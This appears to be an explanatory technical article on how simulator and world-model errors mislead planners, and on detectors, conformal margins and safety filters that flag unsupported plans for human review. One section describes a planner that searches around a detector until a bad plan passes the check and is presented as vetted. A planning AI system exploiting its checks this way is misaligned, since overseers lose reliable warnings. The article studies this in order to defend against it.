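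Many planners compare a finite list of candidates, as BCOOLER did with its combinations of cooling settings, and the theorem doesn't cover finite lists. For reward functions, Skalse and colleagues proved that, under mild conditions, any finite list of policies allows a reward that orders the list differently from the true reward but never reverses a pair. The newer paper shows that the corresponding claim fails for simulators, but its counterexample is a task with three policies that every possible simulator ranks correctly. The result rules out a general theorem but leaves open how often simulators misrank finite lists in practice.

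For a finite list of plans, the simulation lemma gives a more useful test. If no predicted return is wrong by more than B, the simulator cannot misorder two plans whose real returns differ by more than 2B. With a horizon of 10 and a one-step error of 0.01, 2B is about 1.7 on a scale from 0 to 10. Plans whose real returns are closer than that might be ranked in the wrong order.

### The safe horizon

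To separate serious reversals from negligible ones, the paper adds a tolerance, ε. A reversal counts only if one policy is better by more than ε in reality and the other is better by more than ε in the simulator. The simulator's errors on the two policies must then add up to more than 2ε, so at least one of them exceeds ε. If the limit of Lobel and Parr rules out an error that large, it also rules out the reversal. Solving for the horizon gives the safe horizon:

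H = [(1 + ε) + √((1 − ε)² + 4ε/δ)] / 2

Up to this effective horizon, no pair of policies can be reversed by more than the tolerance. With a tolerance of 1, the formula simplifies to 1 + 1/√δ:

| Worst one-step error | Safe horizon with a tolerance of 1 |
|---|---|
| 0.0001 | 101 steps |
| 0.01 | 11 steps |
| 0.25 | 3 steps |
| 1 | 2 steps |

A simulator that is a hundred times more accurate therefore allows a horizon only about nine times as long.

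A small error in a simulator can make it rank two plans in the wrong order. For example, a machine might earn 1 per step until it breaks and nothing afterwards. In reality, its gentle setting never breaks it and its hard setting has a 1% chance of breaking it at each step, but the simulator swaps these probabilities. With a horizon of 11, always using the gentle setting is worth 11 in reality and 10 in the simulator, while always using the hard setting is worth 10 in reality and 11 in the simulator. A planner that relies on the simulator therefore chooses the hard setting and loses 1. With a horizon of 101, the same error would make it lose half of the return, 50.5 out of 101.

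The formula is less restrictive if the tolerated loss grows with the highest possible return. A loss of 1 is 9% of that return at a horizon of 11 but only 1% at a horizon of 101. If the user accepts reversals of up to a tenth of the highest possible return, the safe horizon becomes 1 + 1/(9δ). This is still about 12 steps for an error of 0.01, but 1,112 steps for an error of 0.0001.

### Why the guarantee is hard to use

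The formula requires the worst error over all states and actions, including those nobody has recorded. One badly modelled region is enough to cut the safe horizon to two steps, even if the planner never enters it. With six cases, as in the AI Clinician's recommendation for the bypass patient, an estimated 50% chance has a standard error of about 20 percentage points. Reducing this error to one point would take 2,500 cases for that single combination of state and treatment.

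Positions and speeds vary continuously for most robots, which adds a further difficulty. If a simulator predicts with certainty that a block will stop at 10.0 cm and it always stops at 10.1 cm, the error is 1, because all the predicted probability is in the wrong place. The error would be the same if the block flew across the room. The paper proves its theorems for a finite number of states and leaves the continuous case to future work.

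The worst error is a rough guide to the damage, even when someone can compute it. The paper includes two more three-state examples, both with a horizon of 10. A simulator with a worst error of 0.81 had a largest reversal of 0.66, while one with a smaller worst error, 0.64, had a largest reversal of 4.35. The formula allowed reversals of about 8.8 and 8.5.

Shortening the horizon keeps the planner within the guarantee but makes it neglect later rewards, as the short-horizon visual planners did when a task required a detour.

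### Average error as a substitute

Developers can seldom bound the worst error, so they usually report the average error on recorded data. Lambert, Amos and colleagues (2020) found in *Objective Mismatch in Model-based Reinforcement Learning* that more accurate next-step predictions do not always lead to better control. They called this "objective mismatch" because developers train the model to predict but then use it to earn reward.

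*Not All Errors Matter* (Wang, Fan and Huang, 2026) compares prediction errors that affect the task with errors that don't. In its small grid world, an agent must fetch a key, open a door and reach a goal. Twelve numbers describe each state. Six are relevant to the task, such as the positions of the agent and the key, and the other six describe distractions, such as an object that moves at random. The researchers predicted each next state using the exact rules, then added noise, sometimes to the relevant numbers and sometimes to the distractions.

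Two of the resulting simulators had almost the same total error, 0.151 and 0.152. The planner reached the goal 97% of the time with the simulator whose added noise was all in the distractions, but 37% of the time with the one whose noise was mostly in the relevant numbers. Across 55 simulators, success had a rank correlation of only −0.25 with total error, compared with −0.84 with error in the relevant numbers alone.

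The task determines which numbers are relevant. In a second version of the task, a colour that had been a distraction showed which of two goals was safe. With a simulator that often got the colour wrong, success fell from 97% to 82%, although the simulator's predictions were no worse than before.

The experiment's design partly guarantees its result, because the planner uses only the six relevant numbers and noise in the others cannot affect it. The seven simulators that learned from data are a harder test, and neither measure ranked them reliably. Planning with the simulator that had the lowest error on both measures succeeded only 4% of the time. That simulator had learned without the distractions, and its rollouts drifted into states unlike its training data.

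Another learned simulator was trained only on random movements, in which the agent rarely picked up the key. It predicted that the agent would usually not be holding the key after picking it up. Its average error was still small because pickups were so rare, but every plan that went through the door looked hopeless, and the agent never succeeded.

Video models show a similar gap on a much larger scale. *World-in-World* (2025) reports that success at tasks depends more on how well a model's predictions respond to actions than on visual quality. In *WorldArena 2.0* (2026), the commercial generators Veo 3.1 and Wan 2.6 produced the best-looking videos, but specialised robot models predicted movement paths more than three times as accurately. *WorldArena 2.0* also reports only a weak association between success in a simulated test suite and success on a real robot.

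Accuracy still matters. *A Unified View on Solving Objective Mismatch in Model-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2023), a survey, calls the relationship between accuracy and planning performance "highly nuanced" and notes that, in theory, one-step data contain all the information a planner needs. Problems arise when a model is too simple for its environment, because it must then be wrong somewhere, and average error doesn't penalise it for being wrong in the places that affect decisions. Better planning also doesn't always show that predictions are accurate. Chen and Chen's household agents, for example, completed more games with the help of mostly false predictions.

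### Training against a policy that looks for errors

In *Theoretical Foundations and Effective Algorithms for Policy-Aware Simulator Learning*, Dann, Mansour and Mohri (2026) propose a training goal between minimizing the average error and minimizing the worst error. They look for the simulator that minimizes the largest gap between predicted and actual return across policies.

One version of the simulation lemma counts errors only in situations that a policy reaches. With rewards between 0 and 1, the predicted return is wrong by at most γ/(1 − γ) times the total one-step error in those situations, with later errors discounted. If the horizon is 10 (γ = 0.9) and a policy reaches a completely mispredicted situation once in 100 runs, that situation adds at most 0.09 to the error in the predicted return. Under the safe-horizon formula, the same situation would have cut the horizon to two steps.

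For continuous states, they measure error by the Wasserstein distance, which is how far the predicted outcomes would have to move to match the real ones. A block that stops a millimetre from its predicted position then counts as a small error. They prove that no policy's gap can exceed

γ × L × (the largest total error that any policy can collect),

where L limits how sharply the predicted future return can change between neighbouring states. Finding that largest total is an ordinary reinforcement-learning problem in which the reward is the simulator's own error. Their practical method repeats four steps:

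1. A policy collects experience in the real environment.
2. A critic, a separate neural network, learns to tell real outcomes from simulated ones. Its scores estimate the simulator's error.
3. The simulator trains on the new experience to reduce that error.
4. The policy trains to reach states where the error is large, with some reward for doing the task as well.

Without the task reward, the policy might spend its time on the chaotic motion of a robot that has already fallen over. This also shows a limit of the theorem, which Dann and colleagues present as a "duality" between the two problems. The theorem guarantees a small gap in returns when the total error is small, but a large total error may not affect the return.

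In tests on five simulated bodies, the method reduced errors in sensitive situations, such as ground contact, by a factor of 1.55 to 2.2. On the pendulum, the average error rose from 0.055 to 0.076, while the error in sensitive situations fell from 0.178 to 0.081. However, the comparison simulator had learned only from recordings with deliberately poor coverage of those situations, whereas the new method could collect more data on them.

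A second test was fairer because each method could take a million steps in a physics engine that stood in for the real environment. The comparison method collected data with a policy that sought only the task reward. The researchers then trained new policies entirely inside each finished simulator. Policies from the new method came close to the best possible return on all four tasks, while those from the comparison method failed on three. In this implementation, the final simulator was trained on the collected data with a conventional accuracy objective, so the advantage probably came from where the policy had gathered the data. The tests did not compare the new method with uncertainty penalties.

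The guarantee also requires the future return to vary smoothly, so that L is not huge. It is enough that small differences between states don't grow faster than the discount shrinks them, which for γ = 0.99 means growing by no more than about 1% per step. Contact between objects often violates this condition, since a peg that is a millimetre out of place may not go into its hole. If the training data are fixed, the guarantee's bound must be multiplied by a coverage factor, the largest ratio between how often any policy visits a situation and how often the data include it. That factor is infinite if the data omit a situation that some policy can reach.

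The method avoids that problem by sampling the real environment wherever the simulator is wrong. Dann and colleagues acknowledge that such sampling is not always possible and suggest reweighting existing records instead, but they have not tested this. In intensive care, a policy designed to find the simulator's errors would give patients the treatments whose effects the simulator predicts least accurately.

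## Ways to flag a plan the simulator cannot support

If nobody can collect new data where a simulator is wrong, a detector can at least warn people that a plan relies on the simulator's predictions there. Some detectors examine a finished plan before anyone carries it out, and others compare the first real steps with the simulator's forecast. A detector's quality is measured by its detection rate, which is the share of bad plans it flags, and its false-alarm rate, which is the share of good plans it flags.

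### Distance from the training data

The simplest detector measures how far the situations in a plan are from the nearest recorded ones, or how common such situations are in the recordings. Seo, Nakamura and Bajcsy (2025), in *Uncertainty-aware Latent Safety Filters for Avoiding Out-of-Distribution Failures*, tested this with a simulated car that had to stay out of two strips at the edges of its world. Their world model had learned from 1,000 runs that never entered the strips. The resulting filter identified 56% of the unsafe positions when the detector measured only how common the predicted state was in the recordings, and 87% when it measured the state and action together.

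The difference arises because a world model can wrongly predict that an unfamiliar situation will lead to a familiar one. In another of their examples, the car drives into an area that the recordings don't cover, and the predicted state looks familiar only because the model wrongly predicts that the car will jump to a safe place.

*Hallucination in World Models is Predictable and Preventable* compares ways to identify tasks in which the model's predicted images are no better than repeating the last frame. Distance to the nearest training examples achieved an AUROC of 0.73, where 0.5 is chance. The difference between predictions that start from different random noise achieved 0.93, but so did a measure of how much the scene normally moves, which doesn't reflect the model's uncertainty. A detector with a high score may therefore mostly be detecting busy scenes.

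### Disagreement along the whole plan

Ensemble disagreement did better than either measure of familiarity in the car test. A filter built using it recognised 95% of the unsafe positions and wrongly flagged 7% of the safe ones. To judge a whole plan, a detector computes the disagreement at each step of the rollout and takes the average or the highest value.

Using disagreement as a warning can fail badly on long rollouts. In *Biased Dreams*, Berger, Frauenknecht and colleagues (2026) had Dreamer-style world models predict 50 steps ahead on four simulated tasks, then carried out the same actions in the physics engine. In rollouts from unfamiliar states, disagreement was high at first but soon fell to its normal level, although the predicted body positions were still wrong. In rollouts from familiar states, disagreement stayed low while the error grew.

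The models' predictions seemed to drift towards situations that were common in the training data. If an agent already performs well, those situations are also rewarding, so the models predicted more reward than the actions earned. Flagging a plan by the models' highest disagreement at any step preserves the early warning from an unfamiliar start, which averaging over the steps would dilute. Neither the maximum nor the average helps when the rollout starts from a familiar state.

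Ward, Ho and colleagues (2026), in *Foundational World Models Accurately Detect Bimanual Manipulator Failures*, compared several warning signs on a real two-armed robot that handled cables in a data centre. They trained a world model on normal runs only. One sign was the model's own stated uncertainty, meaning the width of the range it predicts for the next moment. Another was surprise, the difference between the forecast and what then happened. Most failures were dropped cables. The table shows their results beside those from the simulated car:

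| Test | Warning sign | Unsafe cases caught | False alarms |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simulated car, Seo and colleagues | How common the predicted state is | 56% | 1% |
| Simulated car | How common the state and action are together | 87% | 2% |
| Simulated car | Disagreement among models | 95% | 7% |
| Real robot, Ward and colleagues | Distance to the nearest normal example | 55% | 19% |
| Real robot | The world model's stated uncertainty | 95% | 12% |
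| Real robot | Surprise | 88% | 12% |

The robot figures come from only nine failures and seven normal runs. And a technician steered the robot by remote control, so no planner had searched for actions that exploit the model. In a simulated block-pushing task, the model's uncertainty estimate generally rose when the researchers lowered the friction. Khan and Šiljak's ensemble had missed a similar change.

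The chance that a flagged plan would fail also depends on how common failing plans are. Suppose a detector flags 95% of the plans that would fail and 12% of the plans that would work. If one plan in 20 would fail, only 29% of the flagged plans would fail. If half of all plans would fail, that figure rises to 89%, but 5% of the unflagged plans would fail too.

### A check in a second simulator

A detector can score the winning plan again with a second simulator and flag the plan if the second score is less than half the first. In the first section's example, the planner chose a badly modelled plan with a predicted return of 2.5 and a true value of 0. Suppose the second simulator's errors on such plans also have a standard deviation of 1 and are independent of the first simulator's errors. The detector will then flag this plan 89% of the time. It will almost never flag one of the well-modelled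 plans.

If the errors have a correlation of 0.8, the detection rate falls to 11%. These rates come from an idealised calculation, but they show that independence matters more than accuracy here. Simulators built by separate teams can still share errors, for example if both teams treat a flexible frame as rigid or train their world models on the same recordings.

### Surprise during the first steps

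Surprise uses evidence from outside the simulator, so it can expose errors that every model in an ensemble shares. In *When World Models Lie*, Cao and Bansal (2026) trained a world model on a simulated car, then added a slippery zone that made the car travel 1.5 times as fast. Ensemble disagreement stayed below its alarm level until the car hit an obstacle. Surprise rose sharply as soon as the car entered the zone, early enough that a filter based on surprise could steer the car away.

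This warning comes only after the plan has started. That is soon enough for a robot that checks its cameras many times a second and can still stop, but too late to help much with a dose whose effect appears days later, or with a plan that follows the forecast closely until an irreversible step.

Surprise also doesn't reveal whether the simulator or the sensor is wrong. In *World Model Robustness via Surprise Recognition* (CVPR 2026), Zollicoffer, Chopra and colleagues assume that the sensor is at fault. Their agent compares its world model's estimate of the current situation before and after taking in the sensor readings. If the difference is unusually large, the agent looks for a subset of its sensors that gives the least surprise and ignores the others. An agent with only one camera ignores images that the model reconstructs unusually badly and relies on its own predictions until the images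 improve.

This made simulated cars drive better when glare, jitter or other noise corrupted the images. The main results are driving scores, not detection and false-alarm rates. In the tests with several sensors, at least one always worked, and the researchers corrupted the images, not the physics. On the slippery road, the same rule could make the agent discard the observations that showed its model was wrong. If several independent sensors contradict the forecast in the same way, the model is more likely to be wrong than the sensors.

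### Setting margins from past errors

All these signs need a threshold, which conformal prediction sets from past cases. Suppose an engineer has 99 past plans with known predicted and actual returns. She ranks them by how much the simulator overestimated their returns, from least to most, and takes the 95th overestimate as her margin. If the margin is 6, she can report a new plan with a predicted return of 30 as "at least 24". If the new plan comes from the same source as the other 99, its overestimate is equally likely to fall at any of the 100 places in the combined ranking, so it has a 5% chance of exceeding the margin.

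The method works with any simulator, however poor, because a worse simulator produces a wider margin. But it needs at least 19 past cases for a 5% error rate and 99 for a 1% rate.

The choice of past cases determines which error the method limits. Seo and colleagues and Ward and colleagues set their thresholds on ordinary runs, which limits false alarms but not missed failures. Mootz, Amani and Akhavian (2026), in *Measuring the Conservatism of Latent Safety Filters for World Models*, instead used 598 recorded unsafe actions in a simulated maze and set the threshold to let about 2% of such actions through. This limits missed failures, but a useless detector could do the same by flagging nearly everything. Their three filters blocked between 16% and 32% of the safe actions.

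The guarantee also holds only on average. One filter, which took the codes from the planner's own world model as input, accepted 1.8% of all unsafe actions but 15.3% of those made unsafe by a block in the maze. The block was visible in the camera images but missing from the codes. A filter with its own image encoder, trained on safety labels, accepted 2.9% of the actions that the block made unsafe.

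### Why the margin fails for the chosen plan

Conformal prediction requires the new plan to come from the same source as the past ones, and a planner's winner does not. If 5% of forecasts are too high by more than the margin, then about five of every 100 candidates are, and the planner tends to pick one of those five. When all candidates are equally good and their errors are independent, the winner is the one with the largest error. It breaks the margin whenever any candidate does:

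| Candidates | Chance that the winner breaks a 5% margin | Past cases needed for a margin that holds for all candidates at once |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5% | 19 |
| 10 | 40% | 199 |
| 100 | 99.4% | 1,999 |
| 9,000 | Almost 100% | 179,999 |

If a planner picks the best-scoring of 100 equally good candidates with independent forecast errors, a forecast with a stated reliability of 95% is right less than 1% of the time for the chosen plan. The failure is usually milder because real candidates differ in quality and share some of their errors. *Inference conditional on selection* (2026), a review, describes the same problem with ordinary confidence intervals. *Theoretical Foundations of Conformal Prediction* (2024), a textbook, warns that for cases singled out as interesting, prediction sets can contain the true outcome far less often than stated.

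One correction, used in the last column of the table, divides the 5% among all the candidates. With 100 candidates and normally distributed errors, this increases the margin from 1.6 to 3.3 standard deviations. The correction is simple but needs a lot of data. It also assumes that the candidates resemble the past cases, which is doubtful when a search has refined them over many rounds.

Another approach compares the chosen plan only with cases that remain comparable after selection. *Confidence on the Focal* (2024) develops a version of conformal prediction whose coverage holds for the selected cases. For a planner, the natural comparison group is its own past proposals. If a company has the predicted and actual returns of 19 plans that the same planner chose in the same way, it can use them to set a margin of error that the next plan has at most a 5% chance of exceeding. But a longer search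 or a new simulator makes the old record a poor guide, and in medicine nobody knows what would have happened under the proposals that doctors rejected.

*Flexible Inference for Winners with Conditional Validity* (2026) addresses experiments in which researchers pick the best few candidates and estimate their effects from the same data. Its method is meant to give intervals that are valid for the particular winners chosen, whereas some earlier methods are valid only on average over all possible winners. Such corrections handle random estimation error but would not help with an effect that the simulator leaves out, like the glue in the first section.

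Robot filters of this kind do not yet use these corrections. Mootz and colleagues calibrated their filter on random actions and left planner-proposed actions for future work.

### When the planner searches around the detector

A detector is also a model with errors, and a planner that can keep trying until a plan passes will exploit them. In the first section's example, the simulator judged 100 bad plans inaccurately and 100 good plans accurately. Suppose a detector flags 90% of the bad plans and none of the good ones. If it checks only the plan the planner finally chooses, it stops a bad one nine times in ten.

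If the planner discards flagged plans and continues down the list, about ten bad plans remain. The highest predicted return among them averages 1.5, compared with 1.25 among the good plans, so a bad plan still ranks first about two times in three. The user then receives that plan with the reassurance that it passed the check.

The same thing can happen when the search is for safety rather than reward. *Modeling Latent Disturbances for Robust Decision-Making in World Models* (2026) notes that a policy trained only to keep a robot safe can exploit the world model's errors and overestimate how safe it is. The paper's remedy is to count uncertainty as part of the danger, much like the training penalties for policies learned from recordings. This steers the search towards plans the model can support, but it also makes the search optimise against the uncertainty measure.

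A sensible compromise is to use one warning sign during the search and keep a different one for a single check at the end. If the plan fails the final check, the planner should not search again using that check as a guide. The final check should also use different information from the planner, since the filter that read the planner's codes in the maze could not detect the block either. Surprise has an advantage here because a planner cannot search against observations that don't exist yet.

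### Asking, waiting and testing

Once a plan is flagged, the agent can decline to recommend anything, which suits situations where doing nothing is safe or people already have a sound routine. It can also ask for help. *Robots That Ask for Help* (Ren et al., 2023) describes KnowNo, a method for robots that plan with a language model. The model lists several possible next steps and gives each a probability. Conformal prediction then uses past tasks with known answers to set a probability cut-off that keeps the right step in a chosen share of tasks. The robot acts if only one step remains and asks for help if several do. For example, a robot told to put "the bowl" in the microwave should ask when it sees both a metal bowl and a plastic one.

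That question works because the person knows the answer. A person can say which bowl to heat but may not know whether a plastic wheel will grip a bump. When the person can't answer, a flag should lead to a measurement instead. Cao and Bansal have since used a related form of calibration, based on whole runs rather than single steps, to decide how cautious a robot should be.

A small real-world trial can measure how well the plan works. Because the team chooses the plan before the trial, selection doesn't inflate the results as it does simulated scores. But a few successes are weak evidence, since even after ten out of ten, a true failure rate of 26% is still within the usual 95% confidence limit. If the plan's early steps are reversible, the team can carry out only those and compare the results with the simulator's forecast, though the plan can still fail at a later step.

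### Filters that treat unfamiliar states as unsafe

A safety filter takes over automatically after a flag. It checks each proposed action and, if the action looks unsafe, switches to a fallback. (The data-centre systems described earlier also return to fixed rules.) Seo and colleagues built a filter called UNISafe that counts unfamiliar situations as failures:

1. Train a world model on recorded runs, including some failures, and an ensemble that predicts its next code.
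2. Set a disagreement threshold with conformal prediction. Treat any step above it as a failure, just like a collision.
3. Inside the world model, learn how close the robot will come to failure from each state even if it does its best, and learn the fallback policy that stays furthest from failure.
4. On the robot, predict the state after each proposed action. If that state is too close to failure, use the fallback.

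They tested the filter on a simulated robot arm that had to pull the middle block out of a stack of three without dropping the top one. These are the results from 1,000 starting positions:

| Filter | Succeeded | Failed | Did not finish |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 58% | 41% | 1% |
| Known failures only | 68% | 30% | 1% |
| Known failures and unfamiliar steps (UNISafe) | 72% | 20% | 8% |
| The same, but with an uncertainty measure that includes ordinary randomness | 54% | 18% | 28% |

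Half the failures remained, and the filter intervened often. The cruder alarm in the last row prevented slightly more failures but left many more attempts unfinished. The team also used a real robot arm to replay 50 recorded runs of the block game Jenga in which the tower had toppled. UNISafe prevented more collapses than a filter that accounted for only the recorded kinds of failure.

Later tests found that UNISafe intervened too much in some situations and too little in others. In a simulated task where an arm had to put a globe on a shelf without knocking over a vase, Cao and Bansal found that UNISafe often treated ordinary states as unfamiliar and stalled. Their own surprise-based filter uses recent forecasting errors to work out which states are plausible, then acts on the most dangerous one. They compared four filters in 480 runs on a real arm that used a dustpan to throw a tomato into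 a bin. UNISafe coped well when the arm suddenly jerked the tomato out of the pan, which it recognised as unfamiliar. When the camera images arrived late, the models still agreed with one another, and the best of the other filters rescued half as many throws as the surprise-based one.

In maze tests by Mootz and colleagues, how well a filter worked with a planner depended heavily on the information the filter used. Without a filter, the planner reached 72% of the reachable goals, but 48% of all runs ended in a collision. A filter with its own encoder cut collisions to 7% without reducing the share of goals reached. A filter that used the planner's codes cut collisions to 4%, but the planner reached only 39% of the goals because the filter blocked so many safe actions that the planner often got stuck.

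Filters can become less restrictive as robots collect data. Frauenknecht and colleagues describe one, Dyna-SAuR, that lets a policy explore only where the model is reliable and then retrains the model on the results. They report a hundredfold reduction in failures compared with methods that only limit the expected number of failures. Like UNISafe and the surprise-based filter, Dyna-SAuR offers no strict guarantee.

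These methods all depend on having a safe fallback. The ball in the maze could brake, and in 2,500 checked cases it stopped without a later collision. Intensive care has no equivalent action, and the usual treatment is the most familiar option but not necessarily a safe one.

### What a proposal should show

A person who must accept or reject a whole plan needs to see how much evidence supports it. A well-reported proposal would include:

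- the nearest real precedents for the plan's least familiar step, with their number and outcomes;
- the predicted return with a margin that allows for selection, and the number of candidates the planner compared;
- the predicted and actual returns of the same planner's earlier proposals;
- any flags, with the detector's detection and false-alarm rates, and whether the planner could search against it;
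- a familiar alternative, with the same information;
- the first observation that would show the forecast to be wrong, and the last point at which someone could stop the plan.

The number of precedents matters because a forecast can look excellent even when few earlier cases support it. The treatment recommended for the bypass patient had such a forecast but rested on six earlier cases, compared with 161 for the usual treatment. Inspecting trajectories revealed the problem, but few doctors would have time to do that during a shift.

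Some evidence suggests that accurate figures help. In the photograph experiment by Li, Yang and colleagues, people adopted fewer of an AI's wrong answers when its stated confidence matched its accuracy. The evidence on precedents is weaker. In the mock intensive-care ward, where the advice was invented, physicians looked mostly at the recommendation rather than the past cases shown with it. They would probably pay more attention to a count of precedents beside the recommended dose than to one in a separate panel of explanations.
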